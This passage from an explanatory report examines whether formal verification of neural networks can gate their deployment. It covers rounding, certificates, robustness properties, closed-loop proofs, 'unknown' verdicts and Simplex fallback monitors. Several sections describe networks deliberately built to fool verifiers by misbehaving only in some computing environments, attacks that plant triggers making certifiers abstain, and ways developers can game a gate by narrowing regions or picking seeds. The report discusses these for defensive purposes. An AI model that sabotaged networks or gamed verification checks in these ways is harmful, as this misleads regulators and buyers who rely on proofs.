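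General-purpose optimisation solvers are harder to protect, because some of their shortcuts can break soundness. In 2021 Zombori and co-authors published a network designed to trigger numerical errors inside verifiers. Szász and colleagues tested it on tools they had selected and got results for eight set-ups. Three set-ups (MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly) wrongly verified the network, and all three use optimisation in some form. The other five did not make this error. They include β-CROWN, a core part of the competition's winning tool. Six of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition can call Gurobi, a commercial solver, for at least some problems.

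### The network that runs

Careful rounding gives correct bounds on the exact result, but the deployed program does not compute the exact result. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the sum above is at least 0.5. If it adds in the second order, every step is exact, its interval contains only 1, and it outputs "proved". The bound holds for the mathematical sum, but a program that adds in the first order returns 0.

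Szász and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose the deployed program may add numbers in any order. Then for every fixed rounding rule, there is a sum, and an order in which a verifier could add it, for which interval arithmetic misses a result the program can produce. Networks consist largely of sums, so the problem applies to them as well. It also affects CROWN, DeepPoly and the zonotope methods, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or something close to it. Checking every order is impractical, since there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't reliably find the worst order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

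Real programs do change the order of addition. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many units, and how it divides the sum can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it processes at once. Szász and colleagues exploited this by altering a classifier of handwritten digits to work normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost everything in others. One altered network, run with the same library on a graphics processor, classified 98.11 percent of images correctly when it processed ten at a time and 0.11 percent when it processed one at a time.

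The researchers then ran eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on five altered networks. A verifier that covers every possible deployment should not prove any image robust on these networks. All ten set-ups passed this test on the easiest of three networks that respond to the order of addition, and four passed on the second. None passed on the third, or on the two networks that respond to numerical precision. The third network never misbehaved in the eight environments the researchers tried, so its danger remains theoretical, but the other four did misbehave.

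These networks are built deliberately to deceive the verifier, so a developer that verifies its own honestly trained network is unlikely to produce one by accident. The problem matters more to a regulator, or to a company that buys a network from a supplier, because neither can assume that the network was trained honestly.

For ordinary networks, a standard result from numerical analysis offers some protection, whatever the order of addition. The rounding error in a weighted sum of n terms is at most about n × u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, where u is about 0.00000006 in single precision. For the 50 inputs of a typical ACAS Xu neuron, that is three parts in a million. A verifier could add this allowance to the bounds of every neuron, and its proofs would then hold for every order of addition. Where large terms cancel, as in the example, the allowance would be large and the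 verdict would correctly be "unknown". But the method works less well when the deployed program uses fewer digits. With eight binary digits at every step, the allowance for 50 terms would be about a fifth of the sum of their absolute values, and many proofs would fail.

### Proof certificates

A certificate removes the need to trust the verifier at all. Take the earlier toy network once more, with y = h₁ − h₂, where both neurons compute ReLU(x) and x lies between −1 and 1. The property is that y is at most 0.7. The relaxation supplies three inequalities:

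h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x.

The certificate consists of three multipliers, 1, 1/2 and 1/2. A checker multiplies each inequality by its number and combines them:

h₁ − h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2.

The checker does this with exact fractions, and confirms that no multiplier is negative and that the three inequalities hold for this network. How the verifier found the multipliers does not matter. A faulty optimiser might produce multipliers that fail to prove the property, but a correct checker will reject them. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities rules out a violation.

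In a deeper network, the limits of each hidden neuron need their own multipliers. For a proof by branch and bound, the certificate also lists the splits, with multipliers for each final case, and the checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region. The checker needs no search or gradient steps, so it can be a short program. Someone could even write it in a proof assistant, a system for proving code correct. With certificates, users also wouldn't need to trust the code of a verifier such as Vibecheck, which was written by an AI.

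The main drawback of certificates is their size. The best version of the clipping method described earlier needed 1.5 million cases for the ACAS Xu benchmark and 1.1 billion for one stability proof about a small drone. At a kilobyte per case, the certificates would take about 1.5 gigabytes for ACAS Xu, which is trivial to store and check, and about 1.1 terabytes for the drone, which is possible but awkward. Certificates are also likely to cover some networks better than others. ReLU networks need only linear inequalities, while the softmax in a transformer needs inequalities that someone has to justify separately. The vision transformer proofs, which most need checking, would therefore be among the harder ones to certify.

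Ladner and colleagues say research on proof production is growing, and cite *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2026). Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT, which had the most wrong answers after Agate. The competition does not yet require certificates, and its organisers call requiring them a longer-term goal. In the equivalent contest for ordinary software, verifiers already produce "correctness witnesses" for other programs to validate. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports that the organisers cut the time limit for validating one from 15 minutes to five.

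A certificate guards against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but it covers the deployed program only if the inequalities describe that program's arithmetic.

### Making the deployed program predictable

One way to close the remaining gap is to fix the order of addition. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed result if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding as the program. The developer then has to keep the hardware, the library and the number of inputs processed at once unchanged, and a software update can invalidate the proof. Fixing the order should only slightly slow a network of 13,000 parameters, such as those in ACAS Xu. It could slow a large image classifier considerably, because the classifier depends on a graphics processor for its speed.

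The other option Szász and colleagues mention is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order if the total fits in the available space. Rounding then occurs mainly after multiplications, by a known amount that the verifier can allow for. A coarse step may reduce accuracy, and the developer also has to prove that no sum overflows. There are no published figures for the overhead of either option. Tests by Manino and colleagues showed that proving properties of the running code directly is still out of reach for most networks.

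### Asking several verifiers

Requiring two verifiers to agree is the easiest remedy to adopt now. In the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,982 proofs and Vibecheck found 1,947. Requiring a proof from both would have kept at most 98 percent of α,β-CROWN's proofs, and probably close to that, since the two tools had the same number of proofs on most benchmarks. A two-verifier rule would also have rejected any of ACT's transformer proofs that no other tool could reproduce.

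Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence when they share code or methods. SuperSimple computes its bounds with the α,β-CROWN team's library, so a bug in that library could make both tools produce the same false proof. Vibecheck has separate code, but it uses similar slopes for its relaxations and can call the same commercial solver. Agreement also does little to rule out differences between the mathematical network and the deployed program, because nearly all verifiers analyse the same idealised network. All ten set-ups that Szász and colleagues tested missed the same sabotaged networks, so a deployment condition that required proofs from all ten would still have let those networks through.

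## What the proved properties say about safety

The deployment condition's third premise is that the required properties capture the harm people want to prevent. Even a sound verifier proves only the properties someone specified. For image classifiers, the specified property is usually local robustness around some test images, which has little direct bearing on accidents. Rules that cover a whole range of sensor readings are more relevant to safety. Proofs about a controller together with the machine it steers are the most relevant, but they also depend on a model of the physical world.

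### Around a single photograph

Suppose a developer proves that a pedestrian detector is locally robust at 6,600 of 10,000 labelled photographs, meaning that it classifies each of the 6,600 correctly and still does so if no pixel changes by more than one brightness step. A camera on a moving car will practically never take a picture that close to any of them, because a slight shift of the scene changes many pixels by more than one step. Taken strictly, the proofs cover almost none of the images the detector will process in use.

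The proved properties support a statistical estimate. If the photographs are a random sample of what the camera will capture, about 66 percent of new images, give or take one point, would pass the same check. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* warns that high certified accuracy at one radius does not guarantee robustness to other kinds of change or on inputs from a very different source.

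Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested how well such results carry over to new images. They trained ten small networks to classify handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of Mars. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random training seed. Le and Cao then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove local robustness at 100 test images for each network. When they split these images in half, the digit networks with many proofs on one half also had many on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For the Mars networks, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, probably in part because they had similar numbers of proofs, which made differences between them more sensitive to noise.

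### Does a certificate make a classifier secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class cannot change. Researchers often describe this as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is accurate only if the starting image is unaltered and correctly classified. Once the classifier is deployed, nobody knows the true class of its inputs. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate may only guarantee that a wrong answer is stable. Even a classifier that returns the same class for every input can be certified for all of them.

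The choice of distance measure is another weakness. A box of radius 2/255 does not cover a change of three brightness steps to one pixel. A certificate for all changes of Euclidean length up to r covers a box of radius only r/√d, where d is the number of inputs. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs and r = 0.5, that is about 2.3 brightness steps. Rotating the picture slightly can take it outside both regions. Earlier work by Cullen and co-authors showed that an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to guide the search for adversarial examples.

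Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this but expect users to drop other defences because of the word "guarantee", a result they call "security theater". They have no data on how users of certificates behave, and they call for studies of this, so this part of the argument is more a plausible worry than a finding. The second reply is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists who know the limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that less technical decision-makers will come to rely on them too.

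Verification before deployment avoids part of the critique. The test images have labels, so the developer can check that the predicted class is correct as well as stable, and Cullen and colleagues agree that the usual reading of a certificate is correct when the true class is known. But the guarantee then covers only the test images. *MRCert* (2026) provides certificates for live inputs that may already contain an adversarial patch. On ImageNet, it certifies such images more often than an earlier method. The paper also describes how an attacked image can get a certificate for a wrong class if the classifier also misclassifies the clean image.

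### Why nobody can write down "every image of a pedestrian"

A developer would prefer to prove that the detector recognises every pedestrian. But a verifier needs the input region defined by conditions on the input numbers, here pixel brightnesses, and nobody knows conditions that pick out exactly the images containing a pedestrian. If such conditions were known, they could serve as the detector in place of the network.

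Making the box bigger does not help, because a large enough box also contains images with no pedestrian. For example, one photograph might show a pedestrian in dark clothes against a light wall, and its negative would show light clothes against a dark wall. Any box that contains both images also contains their average, which is uniform grey. A good detector finds no pedestrian in the grey image, so the property "the network reports a pedestrian throughout the box" is false for every good detector.

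One way around this is to generate the images with another network. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. (Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) They described each scene by four numbers: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two that capture other variation, such as how visible the painted dashes are. A generator network, trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, turns these numbers into a picture. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs, so a range for each input defines a set of runway images.

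The proofs hold for images that the generator can produce. All its training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. The researchers measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one and noted that an exact match is unlikely. Strictly speaking, then, the proofs may not cover any real photograph. The images are also very coarse. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the reduction from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 grey ones among the simplifications that made verification tractable.

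Ladner and colleagues describe several benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition that take a similar approach. In one on distribution shift, a generator slants handwritten digits, and the classifier must still recognise them. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 properties and found violations of the other eight. The proofs cover only slanting as this generator learned it. Another benchmark tests generators themselves. The generator must produce a picture of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network must estimate roughly the same distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN found violations of 12 of the 21 properties. A generator with such errors would be a poor way to define an input region, though the errors may come from the second network.

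MetaRoom, the benchmark about cameras on indoor robots, uses geometry instead of a generator. It calculates from a detailed 3D scan how each pixel changes as the camera moves, and takes the lowest and highest values as that pixel's limits. This assumes that the scan is accurate and that nothing in the room changes. These limits also allow images that no camera position would produce. A proof therefore covers more images than necessary, but a counterexample may be physically impossible, which could be true of some of the six that α,β-CROWN found.

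Text is harder still, because a sentence cannot be changed by a tiny amount in the way an image can be made slightly brighter. The boxes in the competition's sentence benchmark enclose embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from a sentence's rewordings. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), on which the benchmark builds, calls the resulting problem the embedding gap. Most points in such a box correspond to no sentence, so the benchmark's 662 violations do not show that the classifiers mislabel 662 sentences.

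The box can also contain sentences that should be classified differently. When Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase a user's question about whether a chatbot is human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If the embedding of this sentence lies in the box, a proof that the classifier treats everything in the box as a question about identity guarantees that it misclassifies this one.

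### Inputs with a physical meaning

These difficulties mostly disappear when the inputs are physical quantities. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks take distances, angles and speeds, so a box of inputs is a range of actual encounters, and a proof covers all of them without any sampling. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace has networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some of its properties require the estimate to stay in an expected range whenever the sensor readings are in given ranges. These properties are clearly linked to harm, because an estimate that is too high could leave a worn part in service.

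A rule of this kind still covers only the network's output. For example, in LinearizeNN, a benchmark built on the taxiing network, nine tools decided all 60 questions, and 59 of the properties hold. But the properties concern only whether the steering network stays close to a simpler, linear approximation of itself, not whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

### Following the machine over time

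Closed-loop verification addresses that question by modeling the machine along with the network. The tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the commands the network can give in those states, and uses the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the process from the new set. If no set includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. If one does, the result may be "unknown", because the sets are larger than necessary and the excess tends to grow with each step.

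Katz, Corso and colleagues proved, for generated pictures, that the taxiing aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across the runway's width if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts with a heading error under 10 degrees, it settles near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The result was inconclusive for some states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

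*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four closed-loop tools on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and tells a pilot to climb or descend. At the start, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot is descending towards it. The property requires the vertical gap to stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds, whichever acceleration the pilot chooses from a short list. The three tools entered for this benchmark could not handle every choice efficiently, so they assumed the pilot chooses by a fixed rule. All three tried the middle acceleration, and two also tried the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

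| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Least favourable acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on how hard the pilot accelerates. Suppose the network advises "do not descend" every second. The pilot may then accelerate upwards at 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared. From a gap of 129 feet, the middle value gives gaps of 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet over the first three seconds, and the aircraft then moves away. The lowest value gives 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet, which breaks the rule. A pilot could also vary the acceleration from one second to the next, so even "proved" in the last column does not cover every pilot.

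The property is also an imperfect stand-in for a collision. A near-collision requires the aircraft to be close both vertically and horizontally. The property checks the vertical gap for the first ten seconds, but these two aircraft lose horizontal separation only after 25 seconds. It can therefore fail on a flight with no near-collision and hold on one with a near-collision later.

On the other benchmarks, the tools proved that a car keeps a safe distance when the one ahead brakes, and that a drone reaches its target height and stays there. They found that an aeroplane controller and one of two double-pendulum controllers violate their properties. No tool produced a proof covering all the starting states for a spacecraft docking task or for balancing a pole on a cart. The networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons.

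The verification result can also depend on how the machine is modeled. For a single pendulum, three tools modeled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, and they proved the property. The fourth, immrax, modeled continuous updates and found a violation. A developer could get either result for the same network, but only one of these assumptions matches the hardware.

### Proofs without a time limit

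Closed-loop proofs usually cover a few seconds. A certificate function can extend the guarantee to all later times. The Lyapunov functions described earlier show that a machine settles at its target. A barrier certificate shows only that it never becomes unsafe, which is often enough. It is a function B of the state x, and the developer proves two things:

if B(x) ≤ 0, then x is safe;
if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0, where x′ is the state one time step later.

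If the machine starts with B at or below zero, the second line implies that B stays there at every later step, and the first line implies that all these states are safe. The verifier only has to examine one step, so errors don't accumulate as they do when it follows the machine over many steps. The competition's benchmark on safety certificates requires two properties of this kind. Of its 12 questions, α,β-CROWN proved six and found violations in the other six.

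These proofs apply to a real system only to the extent that the equations for x′ describe it accurately. In the competition's drone stability benchmark, the designers replaced the physics with a small ReLU network trained to imitate it. α,β-CROWN proved 68 properties on this benchmark, and they hold for that network's version of the physics. To apply them to a real drone, a developer would have to bound the difference between the network's output and the drone's actual dynamics, and include that error in the property.

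### Passing by asking for less

A property that holds on a region also holds on every smaller region inside it. Shrinking the region can also make a false property true, and it usually tightens the verifier's bounds. At radius zero the region is a single image, and running the network once shows whether the property holds. A developer who gets "unknown" can therefore nearly always get "proved" by choosing a smaller region, without changing the system.

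Le and Cao's results show how quickly this works. The table gives the average share of test images with a proof at each radius, for the same networks throughout.

| Images | Radius | Proved (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 |

A gate that required proofs for 75 percent of images would pass the average digit network at a radius of 0.006 and reject it at 0.007. It would also pass the average Mars network at 0.0003, a radius twenty times smaller than 0.006, so the percentage means little unless the gate also specifies the radius.

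A developer could also improve its chance of passing by training ten networks and submitting the best. Among ten digit networks with almost identical accuracy, the share of images proved robust differed by as much as 83 percentage points between the best and the worst. Le and Cao object that choosing the best network treats the random seed as a setting to tune. For the digits, however, the networks that did best on one half of the images also did best on the other, so choosing among seeds would have found a network that really was easier to prove robust on similar images. For the Mars pictures, the chosen network might have done best only by chance.

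Closed-loop properties can also be proved for a smaller set of starting states than the original property covers. CORA, one of the four tools, proved the pole-balancing property after its developers cut each range of starting values to 40 percent of its length, which leaves under 3 percent of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues list this as verified, with an asterisk. JuliaReach proved the drone property from starting ranges a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions, but its developers left the official result at "unknown". If deployment depended only on the recorded verdict, the pole-balancing system would be approved and the drone would be rejected.

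Narrowing an input region can be reasonable. After their first results, Katz, Corso and colleagues found that the runway generator produced faulty images near the limits of its two extra inputs, so they cut both ranges from ±1 to ±0.8 and checked that the generator still came about as close to the training images as before. A deployment gate could require a similar check, reporting how many realistic inputs the regions contain alongside the share of properties proved. Casadio and colleagues measured both for sentences. Shrinking a plain box around each sentence produced more proofs but left fewer unseen rephrasings inside. Boxes fitted to the rephrasings did better on both measures, so a developer can sometimes get more proofs by describing the inputs better instead of covering fewer of them.

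## What to do when the verdict is "unknown"

The gate's fourth premise is that refusing on "unknown" is worth its drawbacks. This depends mainly on how often the properties a verifier can't decide turn out to be false. In one large set of competition questions, about 2 percent of them did, so always refusing would mostly have meant refusing over true properties. The figure rises above 90 percent for networks built to hide violations. Developers also usually have better options than refusing or taking the risk.

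### What "unknown" is evidence of

A stronger verifier can sometimes show whether an undecided property was true. SuperSimple, the minimal tool in VNN-COMP 2026, left many properties undecided that other tools settled. In each of the table's seven benchmarks, the tools together settled every property, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both proved every true property, and SuperSimple gave no wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues publish the verdicts but not this comparison, which subtracts SuperSimple's totals from those for all the tools together.

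| Benchmark | Questions | Undecided by SuperSimple | Proved by stronger tools | Refuted by stronger tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 94 | 85 | 9 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Distribution shift | 72 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 257 | 257 | 0 |
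| Total | 1,680 | 482 | 473 | 9 |

Only 9 of the 482 undecided properties, or 1.9 percent, were false. All nine concern ACAS Xu, where the share was nearly 10 percent.

These figures are limited because benchmark designers selected the questions and the comparison leaves out benchmarks on which the best tools also failed. The totals also do not separate an "unknown" from a timeout or a crash, so SuperSimple might have settled some of the 482 with more time. Most importantly, SuperSimple's attack had already found counterexamples to 768 of the 777 false properties in the seven benchmarks. Without the attack, all 777 would have ended in "unknown", and 62 percent of the undecided properties would have been false.

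Let r be the fraction of properties that are false, s the fraction of false properties that the attack exposes, and d the fraction of true properties that the verifier proves. The chance p that an undecided property is false is then

p = r(1 − s) / [r(1 − s) + (1 − r)(1 − d)].

For SuperSimple, r was 46 percent, s was 98.8 percent and d was 47.6 percent. The same subtraction gives quite different results for two other tools on the same 1,680 questions.

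| Verifier | Undecided | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 482 | 473 | 9 | 1.9% |
| PyRAT | 64 | 61 | 3 | 4.7% |
| NNV | 289 | 240 | 49 | 17.0% |

PyRAT missed fewer violations than SuperSimple, but it also proved far more of the true properties, so violations make up a larger share of its "unknown" results. A better prover returns "unknown" less often, but each "unknown" is more likely to be a violation. NNV searches for counterexamples by simulating a fixed number of samples, and it missed 49 violations. How worrying an "unknown" is therefore depends at least as much on the preceding search for counterexamples as on the proof attempt.

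### When refusal pays

Let B be the benefit of having the system in use and H the harm that a violation would cause. Deploying on an "unknown" gains B − pH on average, and refusing gains nothing, so refusal pays when

pH > B.

This is the first section's rule, with p in place of 1 − q and H as the full harm instead of the net harm. With p = 9/482, the harm has to exceed about 54 times the benefit. If the system would save an operator $10 million over its life, a violation would have to cause more than about $536 million of harm, which could result from one airliner crash. The threshold is about 21 times the benefit for PyRAT's share of false properties and about six times for NNV's.

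H is also an average. A counterexample may lie in a part of the input region that never comes up in normal use. In that case, the expected harm is far below the damage of an accident. If an attacker can choose the inputs, the full damage is a better estimate.

Refusal also gives up less of the benefit when it is temporary. If a system has a useful life of five years and one more month of work would settle the question, waiting loses about a sixtieth of B. At p = 9/482, waiting is worthwhile once the harm exceeds about nine-tenths of the benefit. A temporary refusal is therefore much easier to defend than a permanent one, provided that the extra month produces a verdict.

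A value of p from old benchmarks may be far too low for a new system. Researchers have studied the ACAS Xu networks for almost a decade, and standard attacks work well on them. Suppose that 10 percent of a new system's properties are false, that the attack used on it exposes only half of those, and that the verifier proves true properties as often as SuperSimple did. Then p is 9.6 percent, and the threshold falls from 54 times the benefit to about ten times.

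An adversary can make refusal the better choice at a much lower level of harm. SoundnessBench contains some counterexamples designed to be hard to find, and SuperSimple left 49 of its 60 questions undecided. Other tools refuted 45 of these and proved three, and one is still open. With 45 of 49 refuted, refusal is the better choice once the harm exceeds the benefit by 9 percent. A buyer who has reason to distrust a supplier should treat "unknown" almost like "violated".

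If regulators sometimes waive an "unknown" verdict but never a "violated" one, developers have an incentive not to search hard for counterexamples. To prevent this, whoever administers the deployment requirement would have to choose both the verifier and the attack used to search for them.

### Many requirements at once

Suppose that a system has 186 required properties, as many as the ACAS Xu benchmark has questions, and that all of them are true. If the verifier leaves each one undecided with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others, the system passes with probability

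0.99¹⁸⁶ ≈ 0.15.

The gate would refuse about 85 percent of sound systems. For the gate to pass 90 percent of them, the verifier could leave each property undecided at most about 0.06 percent of the time.

The verdicts are probably not independent, though. SuperSimple left all of the first 46 ACAS Xu questions undecided. If the verdicts came in ten blocks, one for each property, and each block had a 1 percent chance of failing as a whole, about 90 percent of sound systems would pass. Block failures are also easier to deal with, because one improvement to the verifier may settle the whole block.

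The risk from waivers accumulates in the same way. If each undecided property independently has a 1.9 percent chance of being false, five of them carry a 9 percent chance of at least one violation, and twenty carry a 31 percent chance. If any one violation causes the full harm, the level of harm that justifies refusal falls from 54 times the benefit for one waiver to 11 times for five and about three times for twenty. An official who approves waivers one at a time because each looks safe can therefore approve an unsafe system.

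### Ways to respond

| Response | What has a proof afterwards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing goes into use | The whole benefit of the system |
| Run a stronger verifier | Every property, if it succeeds | Computing time and expertise |
| Split the region and use a fallback in the undecided part | Every property, if the fallback has a proof too | Worse performance in that part |
| Restrict the operating conditions | Every property, within the permitted range | Lost uses |
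| Retrain the network | Every property, if the new proofs succeed | Some accuracy, and all the old proofs |
| Accept test evidence | Only the properties already proved | A remaining chance of failure |
| Have a person decide | Only the properties already proved | Dependence on that person's judgement |

The first step is to run a stronger verifier. The time limits for all 1,680 questions in the seven benchmarks add up to 43.5 hours, and within those limits stronger tools settled every question that SuperSimple had left open. Refusing deployment based on SuperSimple alone would have been hard to justify. A refusal is easier to justify once the best available tools have also failed, since running them longer settles few of the remaining questions.

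When branch and bound runs out of time, it has often already proved the property for part of the region. The developer can let the network act there and use a fallback in the rest. For the earlier toy network, y = h₁ − h₂ with x between −1 and 1, a verifier with a poor choice of slope proves that y is at most 0.7 only for x up to 0.4. A program that runs the network when x ≤ 0.4 and returns 0 otherwise outputs at most 0.7 for every x in the region.

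How much the fallback disrupts operation depends on how often the system enters the region where the verdict is unknown. For example, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues got inconclusive results for a taxiing aircraft at the edge of the runway pointing outwards. An aircraft is rarely in that position, so stopping there would cause little disruption. The method suits systems with a few physically meaningful inputs. It would work poorly for an image classifier verified only around some test photographs, because almost every live image would fall outside the verified regions and trigger the fallback.

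The operator can instead use the system only within the range where the property was proved, for example below a certain speed. This needs no fallback, but the restriction has to be enforced in practice. Otherwise, the proof establishes only a weaker property, which may not cover how the system is actually used.

After an "unknown" verdict, a developer can retrain the network and resubmit it any number of times without raising the chance of a false pass, because a sound verifier never proves a false property. With tests, repeated attempts do raise that chance. If a faulty network has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of ten faulty networks passes is about 40 percent.

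Test evidence can still bound the failure rate in ordinary use. If n randomly chosen situations produce no failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The certification work on ACAS Xu simulated 1.5 million encounters. If none failed and they were a fair sample of real traffic, the bound would be about two failures per million. Such a bound may be enough for a system that nobody has a reason to attack, but it offers little protection against someone who searches for inputs that make the system fail.

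A person deciding whether to waive an "unknown" verdict can consider facts that the formula leaves out, such as whether the undecided inputs are physically possible, but may also be under pressure to release the product. It would help to choose someone outside the development team and to keep the verdict recorded as "unknown" after a waiver. *Robust Privacy* (2026) follows a similar practice for smoothed classifiers. It counts a query that fails certification as an abstention with no certified radius, because hiding abstentions would overstate the guarantee.

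### Checking each input instead of the whole model

One "unknown" can block the release when a gate checks the whole model beforehand, but it affects only one decision when a run-time check is applied to each input as it arrives. With a 1 percent rate of "unknown", the gate with 186 independent properties rejects 85 percent of sound systems, whereas the run-time check sends 1 percent of inputs to a fallback.

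A classifier can abstain when it cannot certify an input. Abstaining more often makes it safer but less useful. *Playing it Safe* (2019) notes that a model which abstains on every input has no adversarial vulnerability but is useless. The paper also tests abstaining whenever the input lies within a fixed distance of a decision boundary. For a deep network, even approximating an input's distance to the boundary takes a lot of computation, which is a problem when a camera delivers many images per second.

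Randomized smoothing, which counts votes over noisy copies of the input, avoids that calculation, but Cohen and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit its abstentions. The attacker alters the image so that the right class would get just over half of the votes and another class just under half. The smoothed classifier's answer is unchanged, but the vote is so close that the procedure often abstains.

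*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) demonstrates a similar attack during training, which plants a hidden trigger that makes the certifier abstain. The paper concludes that a fallback has to be able to handle the full load, even if tests on harmless data suggest that it will rarely be needed. For example, if a service processes 10,000 images an hour and sends the 1 percent it cannot certify to human reviewers, it needs enough reviewers for 100 images an hour on a normal day and for 10,000 during an attack. If it doesn't have them, the attacker can shut the service down without causing any wrong classifications.

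### A fallback that makes the verdict less important

Control engineers have long used a design called the Simplex architecture to run controllers they cannot verify. It combines a high-performance controller, a simpler controller with a safety guarantee, and a monitor that switches between them. Let R be a set of states within which the simple controller can provably keep the machine. At each step, the monitor computes every state the machine could reach by the next step, whatever the high-performance controller commands. If all of these states lie in R, the high-performance controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over, and it can still keep the machine in R because the current state is in R.

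Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and a fallback controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. A monitor checks the distance to the wall every tenth of a second, and the car can accelerate by at most 3 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the car covers 2.0 metres before the next check and reaches 20.3 metres per second. It then needs 20.3²/(2 × 5) = 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore switches to the fallback controller once the distance is below about 43.2 metres. Above that distance, the network may issue any command. The safety argument uses no property of the network, so it holds even when the verdict on the network is "unknown".

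In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) apply this design to neural controllers, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition. Their system also protects against faults that no network verifier covers. The software that runs neural networks is large, open to attack and unpredictable in its timing, so they run it on an isolated part of the computer. The monitor and the simple controller run on another part and can take over if the network's command arrives late. They tested this on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback prevented faults from the learned component. The two demonstrations show that the design can run on a single small computer, but they do not give a failure rate.

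Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable. A common remedy, called hysteresis, is to return control to the network only once the machine is well inside the safe set, so that control does not switch back and forth at the edge.

The larger problem is that a cautious fallback restricts the network. If the car's developer can guarantee only half the braking force, perhaps because the road may be wet, the monitor has to take over at 84 metres instead of 43. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by computing the safe set for the current conditions while the machine is running. Its method also chooses among several fallback controllers, which enlarges the range in which the main controller may act. The paper's path-tracking system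 stayed safe under injected faults.

The fallback only has to keep the system safe, not do the network's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also accepts that the fallback may perform worse. Stopping is enough for a rover, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback that can keep flying. Many uses of AI have no safe default. A program that screens X-rays, for example, cannot return "healthy" when in doubt. Its fallback is a radiologist, which brings back the problem of load.

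This design is harder to apply to perception. The car's monitor needs to know the distance to the wall, which a laser scanner can measure without a neural network. If only the network can recognise the hazard, the monitor depends on the component it is supposed to check. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the design to perception and lets the safe and learned components cooperate, partly to reduce needless fallbacks, but safety still depends on what the simpler component can detect. Several machines together are also harder to protect than one. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version in which every agent has its own monitor and safety depends on how the agents interact as well as on each decision.

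Where a simple controller provides a good fallback, verifying the network is still worthwhile because it can improve performance. If the network is proven to behave well in some range, the monitor can leave it in control there. If the verdict is "unknown", the monitor uses the simple controller, which reduces performance but not safety. To establish safety, the developer has to prove properties of the monitor and the simple controller, which are usually much easier to analyse than the network.

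### When the network keeps changing

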